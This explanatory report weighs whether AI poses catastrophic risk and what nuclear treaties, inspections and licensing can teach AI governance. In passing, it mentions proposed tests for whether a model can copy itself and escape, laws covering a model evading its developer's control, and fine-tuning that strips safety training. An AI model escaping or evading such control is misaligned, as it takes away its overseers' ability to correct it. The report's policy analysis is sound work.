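# Which technologies pose catastrophic risk, and what nuclear governance can teach AI governance

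## Nuclear technology, AI and the comparison between them

Nuclear governance is the treaties, inspections and licensing rules that states use to limit who may hold nuclear weapons and how companies may run reactors. No international system of that kind exists for artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 company executives, senators and scholars have proposed one, and many of them start from features of the nuclear model, such as international inspectors or a licence for the most powerful systems.

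The value of such proposals depends on two questions. The first is whether AI poses a global catastrophic risk, meaning the possibility of an event that seriously damages human well-being across the world (authors disagree about how much damage counts). Nuclear weapons are the usual yardstick. "AI" covers things with very different dangers: deepfakes, which are realistic audio, images or video of events that did not happen; autonomous cyber systems, which find targets, break in and spread without a person directing each step; and frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The second question is which parts of nuclear governance would work for AI, and which depend on conditions that AI lacks, such as a scarce material that an inspector can weigh.

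Whether AI poses catastrophic risk and what nuclear governance can teach AI governance are related questions, because people propose nuclear-style measures such as international inspections when they believe AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology. Even if they are right about the danger, these measures may be the wrong remedy. *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (Kamel, 2024) distinguishes two uses of the comparison. Some people mean that humanity has released another immense force, for good or ill. Others mean that the agencies and verification methods of the nuclear age hold practical lessons for AI.

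### Fission, bombs and reactors

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus breaks into two lighter ones and releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Those neutrons can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Physicists write *k* for the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one, runs at a steady rate if *k* is one, and grows if *k* is above one. After *n* generations, a single fission leads to an average of *k*ⁿ fissions.

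A nuclear bomb raises *k* far above one for an instant. If *k* is two and each generation lasts about ten billionths of a second, eighty generations split about a kilogram of uranium in less than a millionth of a second. This releases roughly as much energy as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945.

A reactor holds *k* at one by sliding neutron-absorbing rods in and out of the core. A small share of the neutrons emerge seconds after fission, which gives the control system time to respond. Power-reactor fuel is too dilute to explode like a nuclear bomb, but if a reactor loses its cooling, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material.

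The hard part of building a bomb is obtaining the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain its chain reaction. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs or slows neutrons without sustaining the reaction. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by weight. It turns the uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges, where the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. Each centrifuge separates only a little, so the plant links many of them in a cascade. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons designers want about 90 percent.

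Another route is plutonium, which forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A state must then extract it chemically from intensely radioactive spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Both routes require a large and expensive industrial plant, whereas the basic principles of bomb design have been public for decades.

The amounts of nuclear material involved are small enough to count. Kamel notes that nuclear inspectors organise their work around a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Even a perfectly efficient plant would need about 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium to extract that much uranium-235.

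*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) draws a fairly sharp line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade and without reprocessing. The paper points to the nuclear energy arrangements that the United States pursues with nearly 50 countries, in which the partner receives fuel and agrees not to enrich. It goes too far in saying that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, since France reprocesses spent fuel to make new reactor fuel. And a centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can make bomb material if its operators run the gas through more stages, so the line between peaceful and military use is real but has to be monitored.

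Three kinds of institution share that work and the related work of keeping reactors safe:

- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* dates to 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and applies safeguards, the measures by which it checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.
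- The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, supplies the promises that the inspectors check. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states. The other members renounce the weapons and in return gain access to the peaceful uses of the technology, an exchange that diplomats call the "grand bargain".
- A national reactor regulator, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the United States, decides whether a company may build and run a particular plant, and can take the licence away.

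An "IAEA for AI" is therefore a different proposal from reactor-style licences, though the same people often call for both. IAEA inspectors account for nuclear material across borders but cannot refuse an operator permission to start a reactor. The American regulator can refuse that permission, but only for reactors in the United States.

### How developers build and release AI models

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that start out random. During training, software gives the network a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every word that might come next. The software then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have made the actual next word more likely, and adjusts the weight in that direction. It repeats this across trillions of words. Later rounds of training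 reward useful answers and completed tasks, and teach the model to refuse some dangerous requests. Developers don't program the resulting abilities line by line, so they have to test a new model to find out what it can do.

All this takes compute, the computing power that trains or runs a model, which engineers count in arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text: two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For a model with one trillion weights and twenty trillion tokens of text, that gives

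6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

(Many large models use only some of their weights on each token, so they need proportionally less computation.) A single specialised chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 9,500 years to do the job, and 40,000 of them would take about three months.

AI therefore depends on chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out huge numbers of multiplications at once. Klyman and Piliero find more differences than similarities between nuclear technology and AI, but they consider their shared dependence on finite physical inputs the one fortunate similarity. In 2024 they estimated that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply of compute.

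AI developers, however, are mostly companies. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. The leading AI models come from private laboratories that sell access to them, whereas the first atomic bomb came from a military programme during the Second World War.

Training an AI model produces a file of weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a paperback. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, using a tiny fraction of the chips that training took, so it matters a great deal who gets the file.

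With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send in requests and receive answers. The developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or decide who gets access. For example, according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Anthropic first shared its Claude Mythos 5 model only with trusted parties, so that they could patch weaknesses in their software.

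Anyone may download an open-weight model, so outside researchers can study it and small companies can build on it without asking permission. The developer cannot recall the copies. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data they choose. Klyman and Piliero point out that fine-tuning strips away a model's safety training easily and at little cost.

### Who compares AI with nuclear technology

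The comparison became a matter of policy over two weeks in May 2023. On 16 May Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. The U.S. Senate's transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, shows that senators, not Altman, brought up reactors. Lindsey Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should need licences too. Altman said yes. When Peter Welch later repeated the point, Altman called it "a great analogy".

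When Senator Richard Durbin asked how any American agency could reach developers abroad, Altman answered, "We've done it before with the IAEA." He thought the same approach could work for AI because the chip supply chain is narrow, few GPUs are competitive, and the United States has power over the companies concerned.

He also described a licensing agency that would cover efforts above a certain scale of capability, require models to pass specific tests before release, including one for whether a model can copy itself and escape, and bring in independent auditors. He said a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which efforts to cover, but he preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as help someone create a new biological agent.

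The other witnesses were less enthusiastic about the nuclear model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also wanted licensing but leaned towards the model of the Food and Drug Administration, which requires companies to argue that the benefits of their products outweigh the harms. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that regulators, including the IAEA, fail far more often than they succeed.

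Six days later Altman and two colleagues set out the international half of the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than people in most fields. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts above a threshold of capability or compute, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. It could track compute and energy use to find these efforts, and would not regulate models below the threshold. This body would have more power than the IAEA, which cannot decide whether a reactor may operate.

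The statement that most people remember came on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a single sentence, which urged the world to make the risk of human extinction from AI a priority alongside dangers such as "pandemics and nuclear war". Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. They included Altman; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement proposed no agency, licence or treaty. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that AI researchers should be having the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed.

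Altman's position has shifted since. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that he and other executives urged the Senate in May 2025 to take a hands-off approach. By February 2026 he had returned to the nuclear model. Japan Today's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026) reports that he told a summit in New Delhi that the world may need something like the IAEA to coordinate AI internationally, with the ability to respond quickly as circumstances change.

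In October 2026, Sam Altman reportedly described three possible endings of the AI race to his staff. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information, reports that he favoured an IAEA-style body that would audit the most powerful systems before release and control how much compute the world uses. In another ending, the main laboratories would merge into one organisation modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. In the third, which he called terrible, a single company would get so far ahead that it could cut its rivals off from chips. He also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*.

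Amodei has gone further than Altman on the danger. In a 2026 essay he suggested that the strongest AI systems may soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear material" more than cars or aircraft, which inspection and engineering standards can keep manageable. Daalder takes up the phrase in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* and asks why governments that forbid companies to own nuclear weapons leave them almost free to build a technology that an AI company's own chief executive describes this way.

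Other people use nuclear history to argue for speed. The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and people who cite it usually want the United States to reach advanced AI before China does. War on the Rocks traces this comparison to a 2024 report in which a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to race for advanced AI. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

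That November, the White House's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) also used the phrase, calling for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and putting Wright's department in charge. The order's provisions are more modest than its language. It sets up a shared platform of federal supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools to speed up research in fields such as biotechnology, critical materials and fusion, and it does not direct anyone to build superintelligence.

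In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica* likened the move to Franklin Roosevelt's decision in 1942 to give the atomic bomb project to the military. But Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the US government started the atomic project, oversaw all of it and controlled the technology afterwards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by contrast, built their models themselves and still hold the weights.

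## How catastrophic risk is defined and tested

Under a California law, an AI incident that kills 51 people can count as catastrophic. A widely read paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets the threshold at 15 percent of humanity, or about 1.25 billion people. People who agree on what AI might do can therefore still disagree about whether it poses a catastrophic risk.

### Where different authors set the bar

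Much of the academic literature goes back to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), which defines the term loosely, with two reference points. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, is too small to count. One that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, counts even if some region is unaffected. Bostrom and Cirkovic set no exact cut-off between these points and saw no need for one yet.

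Readers often mistake the upper figure for a minimum. For example, Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes global catastrophes as events that cause roughly that much damage "or more". His description excludes a disaster that kills three million people, which the original wording might include.

Other definitions set the threshold as a share of humanity. Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* says people have sometimes drawn the line at more than 10 percent of humanity killed or seriously harmed, but the foundation doubts that a precise cut-off is possible or meaningful. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), defines "civilizational devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

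In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress set no numerical threshold for a global catastrophic risk. The act defines it as a risk with the potential to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, and reserves "existential risk" for human extinction (quoted in Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). It ordered a federal assessment of six dangers: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, and sudden changes in the climate.

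State legislators need figures to define catastrophic risk, because their laws require AI developers to publish how they manage it, and companies have to know what the term covers. California's law is SB 53, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's is the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended.

Companies also set their own thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", which starts at thousands of deaths. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

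| Definition | Threshold | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk" in California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Decide which risks AI developers must assess and disclose | AGORA |
| "Catastrophic risk" in New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same | The same, for models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York | New York State Senate |
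| "Severe harm" at OpenAI | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Direct the company's attention to the worst risks | OpenAI |
| Global catastrophe, academic definition | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion as a clear case; 10,000 deaths or $10 billion as too small | Mark out a field of study | Bostrom and Cirkovic |
| Global catastrophe as a share of humanity | More than 10 percent killed or seriously harmed (about 830 million people) | Explain why some risks need international cooperation | Global Challenges Foundation |
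| "Civilizational devastation" | At least 15 percent of humanity dead, or world output down by more than half for over a decade | Ask when drastic surveillance or world government would be justified | Bostrom |
| "Global catastrophic risk" in the US act of 2022 | Significant harm or setback to civilisation worldwide, with no number | Commission a federal risk assessment | Pielke |

The two state laws look extremely broad. A single plane crash can kill more than fifty people, and in 2024 the United States had 27 weather disasters that each cost at least a billion dollars. But other conditions narrow them a lot. A frontier model must "materially contribute" to the harm by doing one of three things:

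- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The laws cover only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, a figure that a model with a trillion weights can just exceed. They exclude harm from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. The harm must also come from a single incident. If swindlers used a model to take $200,000 from each of 10,000 victims, the $2 billion total would probably not qualify. New York's law also excludes losses in share value. Otherwise, a 1 percent fall in a trillion-dollar company's shares would be a loss ten times the law's threshold.

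The figure of fifty has no scientific basis. An earlier draft of SB 53, which the California State Assembly analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people. In New York's original bill, the New York State Senate defined "critical harm" as 100 or more people dead or seriously injured. California's legislators halved their number before they passed the law. New York then adopted California's wording in an amendment that the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

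The European Union uses a different term, "systemic risk", and gives no casualty figure. Under its AI Act, a systemic risk is one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and could spread widely, harming public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act's code of practice names four risks that developers must always examine: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. California's list has close counterparts to all of these except manipulation, so a model that misleads voters on a huge scale could fall under the European code but not the Californian law.

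### Why the numbers are so far apart

The thresholds range from 50 people to 1.25 billion, a factor of 25 million. They mostly rise with the burden of the measures they are meant to justify. Requiring a company to publish a safety document imposes little burden, so legislators can set a low threshold. Bostrom considers constant surveillance of whole populations and a form of world government, which nobody should accept to prevent a disaster the size of a plane crash. He picks a level of destruction at which even people who distrust government surveillance might agree to more of it. OpenAI says it set a high threshold to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

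The definitions differ in how much damage they treat as equivalent to one death. Bostrom and Cirkovic's clear case equates one death with $1 million of damage, and the state laws equate one death or serious injury with $20 million. OpenAI's figure is roughly $100 million. A cyberattack that does $50 billion of damage and kills nobody causes fifty times California's threshold for damage but falls below OpenAI's, although OpenAI's threshold for deaths is only some tens of times higher than California's.

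Whether a risk counts as catastrophic can also depend on the threshold chosen. In the federal assessment's discussion of climate change, which Pielke quotes, the assessors borrow a threshold of 25 percent of the population, or 2 billion deaths worldwide. They found no study suggesting a single event of that size, and concluded that even a century of cumulative losses would fall short. The World Health Organization has projected about 250,000 extra deaths a year from climate change between 2030 and 2050. At that rate, the total would reach 10 million in forty years. COVID-19, with some 15 million excess deaths in its first two years, is a clear catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition but falls short of Bostrom's later threshold by a factor of about eighty.

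### The size of an event and its average cost

Suppose a certain kind of disaster would kill 10 million people and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. On average it kills

0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,000 people a year.

Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, twelve times as many as the disaster would on average. Yet only the disaster is a catastrophic risk, because no road accident, or plausible series of them, would kill 10 million people at once. Baum likewise defines risk as probability times magnitude but reserves the term "global catastrophic risk" for the highest magnitudes, whatever their probability.

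Even if every death counts equally, average deaths are an incomplete guide to where governments should spend money. They do support spending on road safety, which probably deserves more money than it gets. But a disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening each year kills nobody in 99 years out of 100, so there are usually no deaths to record and voters see nothing to fix. The chance of at least one such disaster in a century is still 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Hospitals, insurers and food suppliers can also absorb losses spread over many years that would overwhelm them if they came all at once. Bostrom and Cirkovic note that for many kinds of disaster much of the damage comes afterwards, through the effects on social order.

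The same average can also hide a risk of human extinction. An event with a 1 in 83,000 chance each year of killing all 8.3 billion people would average 100,000 deaths a year, but if it happened, nobody would be left to recover or to learn from the mistake.

### Extinction, collapse and existential catastrophe

A disaster could kill 99 percent of humanity and still fall well short of extinction. It would leave 83 million people, roughly the world's population early in the first millennium BC. According to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone across the very different environments in which people live, left any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and overcame people's ability to learn about the threat and respond.

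"Existential risk" covers more than extinction, for reasons Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She starts with the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species, and finds two problems. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, so only early extinction can be a catastrophe. And if humans slowly evolved into another intelligent species, *Homo sapiens* would be gone without anything terrible having happened. She therefore tries defining it as "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

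That still leaves out outcomes that seem about as bad. A nuclear war or pandemic could reduce humanity to a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime could use technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change could permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support. Greaves considers covering such cases by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future.

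Under this definition, nobody alive at the time could be sure that an existential catastrophe had happened, because even a world dictatorship might fall after thirty years. The definition would also count helping a stranger across the road as an existential catastrophe if the help somehow led to a dictatorship a century later. Greaves therefore prefers to ask how far an event reduces the *expected* value of the future, given the evidence.

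Whether premature extinction would be bad, beyond the deaths it involves, depends on ethical questions that philosophers dispute. If the goodness of the world is the total well-being of everyone who ever lives, extinction would prevent an enormous amount of good. The loss of people who would never have existed is less clearly bad if all that matters is how events affect particular people. Some philosophers think the end of humanity would be a net gain because of how humans treat other animals. Greaves points out that they may still dread a permanent tyranny.

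Extinction is easier to test for than the permanent ruin of the future. Both tests involve physics, biology and logistics, but the second also requires judgements about recovery over centuries and about what makes a future valuable.

### How a local failure becomes global

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks every global catastrophe scenario into three parts: a critical system that fails, a way for the harm to spread around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit that harm. A system is critical if disturbing it beyond a certain point could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Examples include the human body, the climate, the food supply and the electricity grid.

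For example, people lack the means to deflect a large asteroid, so prevention would fail. The impact would throw up dust that the atmosphere would carry around the world. The dust would block sunlight for long enough to ruin harvests, and the food system would break down. Without the dust, the impact would be a regional disaster.

Whether a disaster stays local or becomes a global catastrophe usually depends most on how the harm spreads. Avin and colleagues distinguish natural carriers such as wind and ocean currents, human networks such as air travel and the internet, and things that copy themselves, including germs, computer worms and, more loosely, ideas. A self-copying threat on a fast network is especially dangerous because the number of cases can grow with each round of copying, without anyone having to cause each one. A cyberattack could in principle cascade through hospitals, power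 plants and mines at the speed of digital communication.

Breaking scenarios down like this also exposes shared weaknesses. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war could all block sunlight and ruin harvests, so food production that doesn't depend on sunlight would help against all of them. Prevention can also fail for ordinary reasons. Before the 2011 Fukushima reactor accident, which Avin and colleagues cite as an example, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it.

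The scheme describes how a catastrophe could happen, but not how likely one is, or who would set one off and why.

### Who would start it, and why

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable-world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, he argues, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, no authority can reliably solve problems between states, and a few of the world's billions of people would destroy a great deal even if it badly harmed them too.

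In his best-known thought experiment, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Most people would never do it, but a few would. If *N* people can each cause a disaster, and each has a small yearly chance *p* of doing so, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If nine actors each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 0.9 percent. With 100,000 actors who are each a hundred times less likely to act, it is about 63 percent. These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that the actors are independent, which rival states are not. Bostrom calls this kind of danger "easy nukes". A more destructive weapon can be harder to make and still threaten civilisation. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a single small bomb, but civilisation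 probably wouldn't last more than a few years if the same five could release a germ that kills billions.

A technology that only great powers can afford may still be dangerous if it allows a "safe first strike", in which whoever attacks first survives and the other side does not. Even if neither government wants a war, each may attack because it fears that the other will, and knows that the other has the same fear. Bostrom thinks the Cold War would have been far more dangerous if submarines had been easy to track, because then neither side could have counted on striking back.

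In the "worse global warming" scenario, no single actor can do much damage, but millions of people have ordinary reasons, such as money or convenience, to do something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up. A law that covers only single incidents will not address such dangers.

Bostrom adds pure accident, in which everyone sensibly goes ahead with a technology because they wrongly believe it is safe. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations correctly showed that it would not. In 1954, however, American scientists predicted that a new hydrogen bomb would yield about 6 megatons, and 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in this calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

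These scenarios are mostly imaginary, so they can't show that a black ball exists. Bostrom leaves the question open, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none does. The scenarios are useful for judging real technologies because they call for different remedies. For example, better policing might stop a lone bomb-maker but would do nothing about two frightened governments.

### Six questions and three verdicts

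The six questions below combine the tests from these works, but the list is new to this report. It needs a single threshold for catastrophe, and the most usable is Bostrom and Cirkovic's clear case of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. This threshold is global and numerical, and a disaster can meet it without ending civilisation.

1. Can the harm reach the threshold? What counts is the worst plausible event, however unlikely it is.
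2. Does the technology suffice alone, or does it need another hazard, such as a weapon or a war that was already coming?
3. How does the harm spread? If there is no route from one place to the rest of the world, someone has to cause the damage separately in each place.
4. How many actors can start it? A handful of governments calls for different precautions from a million people with laptops.
5. How probable is it per year? A yearly figure allows comparison between estimates that cover a decade and estimates that cover a century.
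6. Can society recover? The answer separates a catastrophe that people could put behind them from a permanent collapse or extinction.

The answers to the first two questions lead to one of three verdicts. A technology is a *main cause* if it can produce the catastrophe itself. It is a *contributing cause* if it can only make another hazard worse or more likely. It is *below threshold* if it does neither at that scale. The other four answers show how urgent the danger is and what might reduce it.

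"Contributing cause" needs a limit. Without one, even telephones and electricity would qualify, since they contribute to every modern war. The California law helps by using the word "materially" and by excluding information that is available elsewhere. A technology should count only if the catastrophe would be noticeably less likely or smaller without it.

The risk of extinction should be assessed separately from the risk of global catastrophe, as natural pandemics show. ÓhÉigeartaigh collects estimates that the 1918 influenza killed between 17 million and 100 million people, so natural pandemics are plainly a main cause of global catastrophe. But he knows of no credible account of how a natural disease could wipe out humanity by itself. At most, it might contribute to extinction in combination with other disasters.

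Some scholars would object to testing one technology at a time. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that the focus on separate hazards is too narrow, because an existential disaster may result from many social, cultural and natural processes, none of which looks catastrophic on its own. The verdict of contributing cause addresses part of this problem, but it doesn't cover a case where ten technologies each add too little risk to be material and together add a great deal.

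### Are the probabilities only guesses?

The question about yearly probability is the hardest to answer, and many people doubt that it can be answered. For a few hazards, we have real evidence. If craters show that an asteroid of a certain size has hit the Earth about once every thousand years, with no trend, the chance of a hit next year is about 0.1 percent. Astronomers can improve on this estimate by tracking the asteroids themselves. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate of 1 in 120,000 that an asteroid more than a kilometre across will hit the Earth in the coming century, which is about 1 in 12 million a year.

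New technologies have no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate risk, as craters provide for asteroid impacts. Bostrom and Cirkovic concede that there is no rigorous way to put a probability on a serious terrorist attack with a biological weapon in the next decade, and that such estimates rest largely on analogy and personal judgement. Specialists' estimates can therefore differ widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that one estimate of the chance that an engineered germ causes human extinction is "extremely low", while another is as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century, or about 1 in 3,000 a year.

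Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people could only ever observe a past in which humans survived. Even estimates based on the survival of early humans depend on a judgement about how similar the past is to the present. One such study put the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000, but a critic replied that modern civilisation has weaknesses that early humans did not.

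Bostrom and Cirkovic reply that it would be "misplaced scientism" to study only the risks that suit rigorous methods, because that would leave out many of the largest risks. They compare an uncertain danger to a cave that may or may not contain a lion. Someone who doesn't know whether the lion is there has good reason to stay out. This is a good argument against treating an unknown probability as zero, but it gives no reason to trust any particular estimate.

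A decision often doesn't require a precise probability. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. It pays for itself if the yearly chance without it is above 1 in 5,000, because halving a chance of 1 in 5,000 would save an average of $1 billion a year. So people need to agree only on whether the chance is above or below that threshold, and sometimes they can. If informed estimates fall on both sides, as they easily may for a new technology, the calculation can't show whether the measure is worth its cost.

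The method has a deeper problem with extinction. If the lives of all possible future people count in full, the loss is so large that almost any preventive measure passes the test, however small the probability. The dispute is then about how much those future lives should count, and better evidence about the technology will do little to settle it.

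## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power as catastrophic risks

The two atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Japan in August 1945 had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year. The higher figure is about a fiftieth of the 10 million deaths that mark a clear global catastrophe. Whether nuclear weapons pose a catastrophic risk therefore depends on what a war with many larger bombs would do.

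### Arsenals and direct deaths

Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's table *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (SIPRI, 2026) lists 5,420 warheads for Russia and 5,042 for the United States, together 86 percent of the total. China has 620, France 370, Britain 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60.

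The global total of nuclear warheads has fallen far below its mid-1980s peak of more than 70,000 (L'Orient Today, *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*, 2026). According to SIPRI, it is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in 2025. Some 4,012 warheads are deployed with operational forces, including 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert, ready for launch within minutes.

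The death toll of a nuclear war depends mostly on the targets. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) draws on a 2022 study, led by Xia, of wars of several sizes. In the smallest, between India and Pakistan, a hundred 15-kiloton bombs, each about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, hit cities, and the explosions kill 27 million people. In the largest, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons hit cities in seven countries, and the explosions kill 360 million.

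The largest scenario is probably too large, because it uses more warheads than all nine nuclear-armed states have deployed and aims every one at a city. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review ordered by the US Congress, used 2,000 warheads in its own largest scenario. It judged that a country would more likely fire about half its stockpile than all of it, and called for future studies to include targets outside cities. In 2019, researchers at Princeton University simulated a war between the United States and Russia in which both sides attacked military forces first and cities later, and estimated 34 million deaths within a few hours.

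All these figures are above 10 million, so nuclear weapons are a main cause of global catastrophe even if all the claims below about smoke and famine are wrong. Someone has to decide to use the weapons, but a false alarm could lead to that decision even when no war was coming. Few people can make it, because only nine governments have nuclear weapons.

### From burning cities to famine

The direct deaths from a nuclear war would occur mostly in the countries attacked. The best-studied way the harm could spread to the rest of the world is through smoke. In the early 1980s, American and Soviet scientists worked out that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause a "nuclear winter".

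The flash of a nuclear explosion ignites paper, cloth and dry wood kilometres away, and the blast then breaks gas pipes and starts more fires in the rubble. If there is enough to burn and the wind is light, the fires can merge into a firestorm, as they did in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki. In a firestorm, rising heat draws in air from every side and sends up one tall column of smoke. A stronger wind drives the fire sideways instead. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) explains that firestorms carry smoke much higher than wind-driven fires do.

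The amount of soot depends on the area burned, the fuel on each square metre and the share of that fuel that turns into soot. Suppose a hundred fires each burn 13 square kilometres, roughly the area that burned at Hiroshima, with 160 kilograms of fuel per square metre, and 2 percent of the fuel becomes soot. That gives

(1.3 × 10⁹) × 160 × 0.02 ≈ 4.2 × 10⁹ kilograms,

or about 4 million tonnes. With 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the same fires would produce only a quarter of a million tonnes.

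The soot then has to reach the stratosphere, which begins at a height of roughly 10 to 17 kilometres. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but there is no rain in the stratosphere, so soot can stay there for years. Soot just below the stratosphere can also rise into it, because sunlight warms the dark particles, and the air around them heats up and carries them upward. Scientists have observed this on a small scale. Smoke from the Canadian forest fires of 2017 and the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere, travelled around the world and lasted for months, although it contained at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot.

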